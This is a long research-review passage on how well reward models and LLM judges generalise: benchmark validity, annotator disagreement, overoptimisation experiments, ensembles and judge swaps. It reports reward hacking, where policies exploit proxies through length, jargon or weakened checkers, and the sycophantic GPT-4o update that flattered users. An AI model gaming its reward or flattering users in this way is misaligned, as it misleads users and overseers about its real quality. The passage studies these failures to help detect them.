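| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered the model's accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. It also increased the model's calibration error, which is the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident about a group of pairs and gets 70% of them right, its calibration error on that group is 20 points.

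LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, in varying amounts. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. A developer therefore can't rely on low confidence as a warning when responses are only slightly unusual. Completely random prompts did less damage than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model judged summaries partly without regard to the text they summarised. (The researchers don't present random word changes as realistic, and heavy changes may alter which summary is really better.)

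They also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using

energy = −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. A pair with translated responses had higher energy than an ordinary pair about 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With translated prompts, the figure was 63%. One weakness of this alarm is that it depends on the overall level of the scores, and training on pairs leaves that level undetermined for each prompt.

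### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Matrices like Le and colleagues' require new training runs, whereas a benchmark applies one fixed test to finished models. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Questions in a separate set, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers.

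In the 2025 results for RewardBench 2, the best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". An average can therefore hide a large weakness in the area a developer cares about. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and *RewardBench 2* suggests that some developers may have tuned their models to the older test. Averages from later papers aren't always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out the questions with several right answers.

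Scores on older benchmarks have risen quickly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results from RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and how sensitive they are to style. On the hardest pairs of responses, an earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.3%, no better than guessing, while the best version of its successor scored 93.5%.

### Do benchmark scores predict useful reward models?

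Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results fairly well. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and its average result on the tasks was 0.87. *ToolRM* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between best-of-32 results and scores on FC-RewardBench, which tests reward models on calls to software tools. The correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on the model that wrote the responses.

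The results of reinforcement learning are harder to predict. *RewardBench 2* also trained a chatbot against each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce worse chatbots, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they were built from a different base model than the chatbot. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning also made the chatbot worse. The paper advises developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model and data, instead of using the finished model.

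Other studies also found weak links between benchmark scores and training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the original RewardBench and training results among top models. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than RewardBench scores. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

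Benchmarks also differ in how well they predict training results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in several languages with 17 reward models. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while scores on the researchers' own benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%. For preferences that vary from user to user, benchmarks predict results poorly even for best-of-n. The best of three benchmarks compared in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results.

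These links are weak partly because accuracy treats all mistakes alike. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some misrankings do no harm in training, or even help. Accuracy measures that allow for this usually predicted results better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A reward model can also be right for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On HelpSteer3, verdict accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.37, while a score that also checked the reasoning correlated at 0.95. However, the models' accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation harder to find.

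### Lost skill or a different meaning of "better"

When a reward model's accuracy falls on a new dataset, the model may be worse at judging the new responses, or the new labels may reflect a different standard. In Le and colleagues' study, human raters labeled Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback. The preferred responses also differed in length, averaging 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. More varied training data may fix the first problem, but if the standards differ, someone has to decide which one the score should reflect.

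Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a reward model correctly applies HelpSteer3's standard to 70% of Anthropic's pairs, and the two datasets' standards disagree on 20% of pairs, independently of the model's mistakes. The model will then match Anthropic's labels on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of pairs. A model that applies the standard correctly to only 62% of pairs would get the same result if the standards never disagreed. The 61% in the first table fits either explanation. To tell which is right, researchers could have people relabel a sample of Anthropic's pairs under HelpSteer3's instructions. The first model would then score about 70%, and the second still 62%.

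*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes a partial version of this test. Its researchers trained reward models on four datasets and evaluated them all on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which they had relabelled with a single strong reward model. Accuracy still depended partly on how well the training comparisons covered those in the evaluation set. The test is partial because only the evaluation pairs were relabelled, so each training set kept its own labelling standard.

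A learned proxy can lose accuracy on new data even when "better" still means the same thing. LeVine and colleagues' translations kept the original preferences, and accuracy still fell, although machine translation may have changed which summary was better in some pairs. Questions with a correct answer give clearer evidence. *MASPRM* (2025) used a reward model to guide a team of AI agents' search for answers. Moving the reward model between two sets of maths problems lowered the share of correct final answers by 3.9 to 9.3 percentage points, compared with training it on the target set. Moving it between two sets of knowledge and reading questions lowered the share by 3.7 to 6.1 points. The transferred reward model still guided the search better than the agents' own probabilities did.

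A model trained on RAIL matched 96.48% of PKU-SafeRLHF's test labels, so the two datasets' standards can't conflict much on those pairs. The lower score of the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself must have another cause, perhaps less informative training pairs.

A prompt can also state which standard applies. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) took existing sets of responses and wrote prompts that each made a different response the only suitable one, then added two paraphrases of every prompt. A reward model that always gives its highest score to the same kind of answer will fail this test, even if it has learned the average annotator's taste well. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response only 49.27% of the time.

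## Moving a score to other annotators

Most prompts don't state a standard for a good answer, so a reward model learns its standard from the people who labelled its training pairs. Developers usually pool the labels, training one model on everyone's choices without using information about who made them. The score then roughly represents the preferences of the group as a whole, not those of each person in it.

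Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. Bradley–Terry training moves the gap between the two scores towards ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, where the model gives a 70% probability that an annotator will prefer A. That probability is correct for an annotator picked at random. But the model ranks A above B for every annotator, so its pairwise accuracy is 70% overall, 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority.

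Optimisation makes this worse for the minority. If a policy initially gives A and B equally often, an exponential tilt of strength 1 makes it give A 70% of the time, which matches the annotators' split, and a tilt of strength 5 makes it give A 98.6% of the time. *PAFO* (2026), which proposes a fairer way to train personalised reward models, treats a model trained on mixed data as a model of the majority.

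### Holding out whole annotators

An ordinary held-out test would produce the 70% figure without showing that all the errors fall on the same people. To detect this, researchers can give two groups of annotators the same prompts, responses and instructions, and hold out all the labels from some people in each group. They then train one model per group on equal numbers of labels from the remaining people, and test each model on the held-out people from both groups to build a train-by-test matrix. If the model trained on group X does much worse on group Y than the model trained on Y does, the groups probably have different standards.

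Holding out all of a person's labels matters because they resemble each other. If they are split between the training and test data, the model can learn that person's habits, and its test score would then overstate how well it predicts strangers. Verhoeven and colleagues' memorisation study kept each user's pairs together for this reason. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), which predicts individual people's ratings, split its data by text, with some annotators in both sets. Its results therefore mix familiar and unfamiliar annotators, but a company entering a new market needs to know how well the model predicts unfamiliar ones.

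Some widely used datasets can't support this test. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data contain only aggregated preferences. The data came from 115 annotators, and 28 of them supplied most of the labels.

### Inconsistency and disagreement

A 70–30 split in favor of A can mean that 70% of people always prefer A, or that everyone is undecided and picks A 70% of the time. Pooled labels look the same in both cases, and two different people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) in both. Researchers can distinguish the cases only by asking the same person twice. People with fixed preferences will give the same answer both times, while undecided people will do so only 58% of the time.

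*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their own preferences. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored personal information about the user, and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better".

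These figures limit the accuracy that any proxy can reach, because a model can't predict choices that people make differently each time. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability p on each occasion, independently. Their rate of agreement with themselves is

q = p² + (1 − p)², so p = (1 + √(2q − 1)) / 2.

A model that always predicted people's favourites would match a share p of the labels, which is 85% for strong preferences (q = 73.9%) and 71% for slight ones (q = 58.6%). These are the highest limits consistent with the data, because they assume that people are equally unsure about every pair. If people are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit falls to q. The limit is therefore between 74 and 85% for strong preferences, and between 59 and 71% for slight ones.

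Inconsistency and disagreement can also combine. In the table, 70% of people favour A and 30% favour B.

| Scoring | How often people pick their favourite | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled score | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| One pooled score | 85% | 85% | 15% | 64% |
| A score for each group | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

When annotators are inconsistent, the pooled score gets 36% of labels wrong. Using a separate score for each group can remove 21 percentage points of that error, but not the other 15.

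The ceilings are rough estimates. Their standard errors are about 6 points for strong preferences and 9 for slight ones, and would be larger if they accounted for there being only ten participants, so the difference between the two ceilings could be chance. The researchers also classed each pair by the strength of the first answer. If people answered less carefully the second time, their first answers are more reliable than the formula assumes, and the ceiling for strong preferences could exceed 85%.

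In the study's main result, its own reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices on 291 strong-preference pairs from held-out participants. Given even a rough ceiling, this may be close to the best possible accuracy, though it seems mediocre against 100%.

### Which group differences hold up?

The PRISM dataset links ratings to information about the people who gave them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated each response on a scale from 1 to 100 without seeing the numbers. In some conversations they could discuss anything, and in others the researchers asked them to discuss their values or a controversial topic.

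The ranking of the 21 models depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. These shifts are weak evidence of cultural difference, because the ranking of the leading models also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people drawn from the whole dataset. Outside Britain and the United States, the researchers recruited 33 national samples, which would average fewer than 30 people each.

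Topic is another confounder. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region did. A model that handles elections badly would seem unpopular with older people. Kirk and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each type of conversation equal weight. They also looked for nearly identical prompts from different people, such as the versions of "Does God exist?" asked by seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Within such groups of prompts, ratings still differed between people. So topic doesn't explain all the disagreement, although one-off ratings can't show how much of the rest comes from people rating inconsistently.

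Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, giving everyone the same everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations. For most prompts, three of the four answers expressed different values, such as traditional, secular or balanced ones, and the fourth was a language model's default. The average position on these values was similar in all five countries, but people within each country appeared to differ widely.

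The similarity between countries is the stronger finding, because each country's average comes from 3,000 people. The spread within countries partly reflects noise. Each person saw 20 prompts, about seven of which would concern each of the two main value dimensions. The main analysis also dropped every case where someone chose the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time, leaving about three choices per dimension for a typical American. On a scale from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular), someone choosing at random three times would have a 30% chance of scoring below 0.2 or above 0.8. Researchers could separate stable values from chance by checking whether each person's score on half the prompts predicts their score on the other half.

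The countries also differed in how often people chose the default answer, from 61% in the United States to 35% in India. Values could explain this, but so could language or style.

For their Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues then collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about a single prompt. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on unseen pairs in this dataset when the pairs came from people with no more than secondary education. They found no difference in these people's topics or English proficiency, but almost all of them came from a second recruitment wave, months after the first, so the effect of education can't be separated from that of recruitment.

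Recruiting more varied annotators doesn't help if the responses they compare are all alike. Someone who wants spiritual comfort after a bereavement can't express that by choosing among four secular answers. On average, only 15% of ordinary sets of four model responses to Zhang and colleagues' prompts contained a traditional answer. Asking a model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. One experiment used preference data to train a small Llama model towards traditional values. The trained model beat the original in 56% of comparisons when the data used PRISM's responses and in 81% when it used deliberately diverse ones. GPT-4o chose the preferred responses and judged the results in both cases, so the experiment isolates the effect of the responses but doesn't test learning from people.

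### Do the differences survive a change of model?

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) in effect ran a proxy swap on group differences. She gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Agreement depended more on the model than on the group. For example, the models' agreement with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

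The order of the groups was more stable. The average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67 across all groups, so the models tended to match the same groups best. These were people from the American South and people with less formal education. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for American citizenship. Swapping the reward model therefore preserved conclusions about income but not about citizenship. However, most categories contain only a few groups.

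One weakness is that the percentages depend on the spacing of a model's scores as well as their order. If the scores are close together, every answer gets a similar percentage, so the model will seem to represent any group whose opinions are evenly divided. This could explain part of the stable order.

The dataset can also affect which annotators a model's labels match most closely. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' content moderation labels with those of human annotators. When the models were profiled on any of three datasets, their labels were consistently furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. On a fourth dataset, the closest groups varied from model to model.

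### From paid annotators to ordinary users

Paid annotators follow instructions and judge the pairs they receive, whereas ordinary users ask their own questions, usually see one answer, and give feedback only when they choose to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey participants might have used different criteria on prompts they had written themselves.

Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM with data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM, and some open models, such as Zephyr-7B, ranked much higher. But PRISM participants discussed more controversial subjects than Arena visitors and asked less about coding and practical tasks. Incentives and demographics also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment.

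In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

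OpenAI's usual checks had looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but this trial had the same flaw as the thumbs-up data, because both measured whether users were pleased. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much harm the thumbs-up data did alone, but the episode shows why a held-out scorer should come from a different source than the training signal.

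### From people to AI labellers

Replacing human annotators with a language model changes the standard by which answers are judged. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users had no consistent preference for answers that used their personal information. When the chatbot's instructions encouraged it to use that information wherever possible, users preferred the answer without it in 49.3% of comparisons and the personalised answer in 34.6%. Automatic evaluators chose personalised answers substantially more often than users did. When users had a strong preference, a language model judge agreed with 59.6% of their choices, and existing reward models agreed with 58.8% on average. Inconsistency in the users' choices can't explain such low agreement, because the study's own model did much better on the same labels.

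An AI labeller may also share the errors of the model it is checking. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model before and after training on Anthropic's data. Even after training, the model disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then labelled the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the humans 86% of the time where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but only 34% of the time where the reward model had disagreed both times.

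A developer who used GPT-4 Turbo's labels to test this reward model would therefore miss many of the cases where it differs from human annotators. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models apply "helpful" and "harmless" in a similar way, which sometimes differs from how the annotators apply them. They also blame ambiguous pairs in the dataset, and some of the human labels may be mistakes. Asking several new people to judge the disputed pairs would help separate these explanations.

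### One score, several scores or a distribution?

The best argument for one pooled score is that it makes the most of limited data. Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups choosing one chatbot for everyone and found that smaller samples were more likely to choose a model the population rated lower. Splitting annotators into groups creates such small samples. Pooling is also reasonable when people broadly agree or when a question has a correct answer.

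A good average can hide losses for a minority. In the American simulation, letting 100 white participants choose the model seemed to produce slightly better results for the population as a whole than letting a representative group of 100 choose, but non-white participants were worse off. No single model suited most people either. The most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's top choice among four responses, compared with 25% by chance. Some of that shortfall must come from inconsistent ratings and from models doing better on some prompts than others.

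Group scores help only when the groups' majorities differ. If 70% of one group and 55% of another prefer A to B, A will score higher in both groups, as it would on a pooled score. If the figures are 70% and 40%, and the groups are the same size, A still scores higher on the pooled score, and choosing it satisfies 55% of people. Group scores would give the second group B instead, which raises the total to 65%. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that separate scores for each country would gain little on everyday prompts, because the countries' averages are similar. Religious or political groups might differ more, but the system would need to know each user's religion or politics.

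*PAFO* tries to reduce the problems caused by small samples by starting with a model trained on everyone's labels and then training it further on the minority's. Another approach, which needs no further training, is to prompt an existing reward model to represent a particular group, but Yang found no evidence that such prompts overcame the models' biases.

A third option is to predict the distribution of people's ratings. Suppose half of users want a spiritual answer to a message about grief, half want a secular one, and everyone ranks a balanced answer second. Each of the three pairs then splits 50–50, so a pooled Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart. Predicting the split for each pair wouldn't help. A model that predicted the distribution of ratings for each answer could show that everyone gives the balanced answer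 a middling rating, while each of the others gets high ratings from half of users and low ratings from the other half.

Estimating the distribution of annotators' answers takes more data than estimating their average. Even ten annotators would split 7–3 or wider on a prompt 34% of the time if each chose between two answers by tossing a coin. Researchers therefore need to combine information across many prompts, and to have the same annotators label prompts again if they want to separate disagreement from indecision. Even with an accurate distribution, developers would have to decide whether a chatbot should give the majority's answer, offer both, or ask the user which one they want.

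## Swap tests: replacing the scorer, the seed or the policy

Testing a proxy on new tasks or with new annotators requires fresh labels. A swap test often doesn't, because it compares one automatic score with another. Researchers may replace the scorer, the random seed behind it, the policy or the LLM judge (or, in studies of AI preferences, the question format). They keep the prompts and outputs fixed where they can, but they must rerun any steps that depend on the replaced part, as they must after changing a seed.

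Researchers need to check both gains and rankings after a swap. A new judge that scores every system 10 points lower changes neither. If the new judge cuts a 20-point lead to 2 points, the ranking stays the same but most of the gain disappears. Scores also vary a little when researchers rerun the same test, so researchers need to know how much they vary before attributing a change to the swap.

### Optimising on one scorer and measuring on another

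Most later experiments of this kind follow a design from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track true quality during optimisation. Human ratings would have taken too many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90% of those labels. They then optimised responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Training on pairs doesn't fix the zero point of a model's scores, so they shifted every model's scores to make the starting policy average 0.

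The gold score first rose and then fell. If R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the results:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means an earlier decline. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on results with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it was still accurate with up to 60,000.

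Larger proxies and more training data both led to better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiment didn't produce an explicit formula for the effect of data. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

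The design's main weakness is that the gold model isn't a person. The experiment measures how well a proxy copies the gold model, so it can't detect mistakes that the proxy learned from the gold model's labels. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this by using a task with an exact checker. Training a model against the exact checker raised its average score on new problems from 0.731 to 0.871. When the researchers trained it against a deliberately weakened checker instead, it scored 0.940 on that checker, but its exact score fell to 0.667. A second weakened checker gave full marks to every answer almost immediately, so the model had nothing to learn from.

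The same test works when there is no separate reward model to exploit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline at higher KL divergence for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model.

### Calculating the missing gain

Suppose a developer optimises a policy against scorer A, and its average score on A rises by 2.0 standard deviations. On a held-out scorer B, it rises by only 0.5. To tell whether 0.5 is disappointing, the developer needs to know how closely the two scorers agreed beforehand. If their correlation on the starting policy's responses was 0.6, a linear forecast for B is

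0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2,

so 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 standard deviations are missing.

Gao and colleagues derive a forecast of this kind for a proxy that equals the gold score X plus independent noise Z. Selecting responses with high proxy scores selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises by only a fraction of the proxy's rise:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When each score is in units of its own standard deviation, this fraction equals the correlation. So in the example, ordinary noise can explain why B rises by 1.2 instead of 2.0, but not why it rises by only 0.5. Such noise also can't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must have contributed to the declines they saw.

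The shortfall may have arisen because the policy moved towards responses that A overrates. But B may also level off among good responses, which would make a straight-line forecast too high. The developer can check this by using B to score the starting policy's responses that are about 2.0 standard deviations above average on A. If A's scores follow a normal distribution, about 220 of every 10,000 responses will lie between 1.8 and 2.2. If those responses average 0.5 on B, the forecast was wrong and there is no real shortfall to explain. If they average 1.2, the shortfall comes from how training changed the responses.

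Two scorers may correlate at 0.6 across all responses because both give higher scores on easy prompts, yet correlate at only 0.25 among responses to the same prompt. If the policy improves by giving better responses to the same prompts, the forecast should use 0.25, which lowers it to 0.5.

The cause can be as simple as response length. In one experiment in *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), training against a reward model cut a chatbot's score on difficult prompts from 71.0 to 25.8. The paper attributes the drop to rapidly growing responses that exceeded the benchmark's length limits. With a length penalty during training, the score was 71.4.

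B may also be wrong about the new responses, especially if they are good in a way its training data didn't cover. A second automatic score can't show whether A or B is right, so people need to judge a sample of them.

Training against a proxy can also lower true performance, rather than just raise it by less than predicted. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model against a proxy and tested it on 320 held-out questions. The model's answers became longer and gained citations and legal jargon, but accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. During training, the correlation between the proxy score and the true score stayed near zero and was often negative, so a forecast based on an earlier positive correlation would have been far too optimistic.

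### Retraining the scorer with another seed

A random seed determines the random choices made in training a reward model, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. Changing the seed produces a slightly different model from the same training procedure. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times and fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data, changing only the seed each time. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

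The seed hardly affected accuracy on the usual held-out pairs. The 25 largest models for judging summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Differences appeared when each model picked the best of n responses and the other models scored its picks. Models that shared the picking model's pretraining gave those responses lower scores than it did, and models with different pretraining scored them significantly lower still. Two models with different pretraining picked different responses from the same 16 more than half the time.

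The first drop is partly unavoidable, because the responses a model selects are the ones it scores highest. The drop between shared and different pretraining is more informative, because neither group of models was used in the selection. It means that a reward model with a new fine-tuning seed, which takes little compute to train, is a lenient check on the original. The gap persisted across model sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of responses diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

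If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should help. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using Gao and colleagues' design. They reproduced the earlier pattern with open models, and also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's labels reversed to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Their ensembles contained five reward models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance.

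Suppose five models score a bad answer at 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score a better answer at 1.2. The bad answer has the higher average, 1.4 to 1.2. The better answer ranks first if we use the lowest score, 1.2 to 1, or if we subtract λ times the variance from the average with λ = 0.5, because the bad answer's variance of 0.64 reduces its score to 1.08.

In best-of-n tests with the reversed labels, Coste and colleagues' ensembles achieved final gold scores about 75% higher than single reward models. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation and, with a small KL penalty, prevented it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

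Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than those with different fine-tuning seeds, and both beat single models, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Their ensembles learned from human labels, which may explain the different conclusion. An ensemble can partly cancel random label errors because they affect each model differently, but a pattern in human labels can mislead every model in the same way. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

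### Training a fresh policy on a frozen reward

A reward model can look good because the policy trained alongside it performs well. McKinney and colleagues tested whether such a reward model could also train a new policy from scratch, using HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that learns to run. The first policy trained on the reward model's scores while producing short clips of movement. A simulated labeller compared the clips, and the reward model learned from the comparisons. The researchers varied the first policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same.

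For each amount of practice, they repeated this process ten times, froze the ten resulting rewards, and trained five randomly initialised policies on each. The resulting 50 relearning runs per setting are weaker evidence than 50 independent runs because they share only ten rewards.

More practice made the first policy better but the fresh policies worse. A developer who looked only at the first policy would choose the reward that was worst at training new ones. McKinney and colleagues suggest this happened because nearly all the clips showed good running after 8 million steps, so the reward model had learned little about how to get from poor movement to good. They didn't test this explanation directly. In their simpler simulated worlds, extra practice didn't significantly increase failures.

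One of those worlds was the two-room example from earlier, in which a learned reward could give spuriously high scores to places in the outer room. With a single reward network, some fresh policies did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse, with true scores near zero. Averaging five networks made the spurious peaks less extreme, and every fresh policy did at least as well as the first. The ensemble barely changed the first policy's performance, so only the policy swap revealed its benefit.

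Replacing the policy doesn't always change the result. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This was a milder test than McKinney and colleagues', because both policies were GPT-3 models that already followed instructions reasonably well.

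### Swapping the LLM judge

To swap an LLM judge, researchers can keep every response and have another model grade it. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of whether chatbots act on needs that users have implied but not stated. GPT-5.4 had written the grading criteria and judged the responses, so the researchers worried that it might favour GPT-5.5, also from OpenAI. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 regrade seven models' responses from 50 of the benchmark's 198 conversations. The table shows overall scores, in per cent, for four of the seven models.

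| Model graded | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |

GPT-5.5 came first under the original judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first under both Claude and Kimi, which ranked GPT-5.5 second and third respectively. The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals extend about 6 or 7 points either way. GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi each got their highest score from the judge in their own model family. General leniency can't explain this, because the seven models averaged 57 or 58% under every judge. However, with only three such cases, it could be chance. Harfi and colleagues found no systematic bias against any company's models.

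GPT-5.5 stayed first under all three judges on one part of the benchmark, which tests whether a chatbot offers something useful after the user says the task is finished. When a user is about to load a car with equipment, for example, a good response might suggest packing it in reverse order of installation. However, GPT-5.5's lead over the second-best model shrank from 25.5 percentage points under GPT-5.4 to 8.2 under Claude and 5.0 under Kimi. The smaller sample contained only about 50 such moments, so a 5-point lead could easily be chance.

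Harfi and colleagues sensibly treat the smaller leads as the more conservative estimates, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was wrong. On 18 of these moments with enough human ratings, the majority verdict exactly matched GPT-5.4's 72% of the time. They didn't run the same human check on the other two judges, so the true size of the lead remains unclear.

A judge swap can also support a result. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) automatically rewrote the instructions of an AI system that searches documents and writes cited reports. OpenAI models judged the citations. On 500 tasks about new topics, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, and repeating the optimisation with two other seeds gave gains of 0.130 and 0.112. Replacing the judges with Claude Opus 4.8 gave a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges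 on the same tasks.

However, this swap covered only 12 tasks. If results on them varied as much as in the main test, the standard error of each gain would be about 0.09, so neither gain is clearly above zero. The evidence that the gain holds is much stronger across topics and seeds than across judges.

Researchers can also replace the scorer used in training and keep the final test fixed. Lumer and colleagues normally gave their optimiser separate feedback on each aspect of a citation, such as whether the source supported the claim. Replacing this with a single overall number turned an average gain of 0.075 on new topics into a loss of 0.021, although they tried only two seeds of each version. In *QUBRIC*, by contrast, using a smaller training judge left the quality of the final policy essentially unchanged.

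Gains are usually easier to compare across judges than raw scores are, because judges differ in strictness. In a human check of 100 pass-or-fail verdicts for *QUBRIC*, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed 1 and wrongly failed 13. Switching from Claude to DeepSeek would therefore raise the pass rate on this sample by 37 percentage points without changing the responses.

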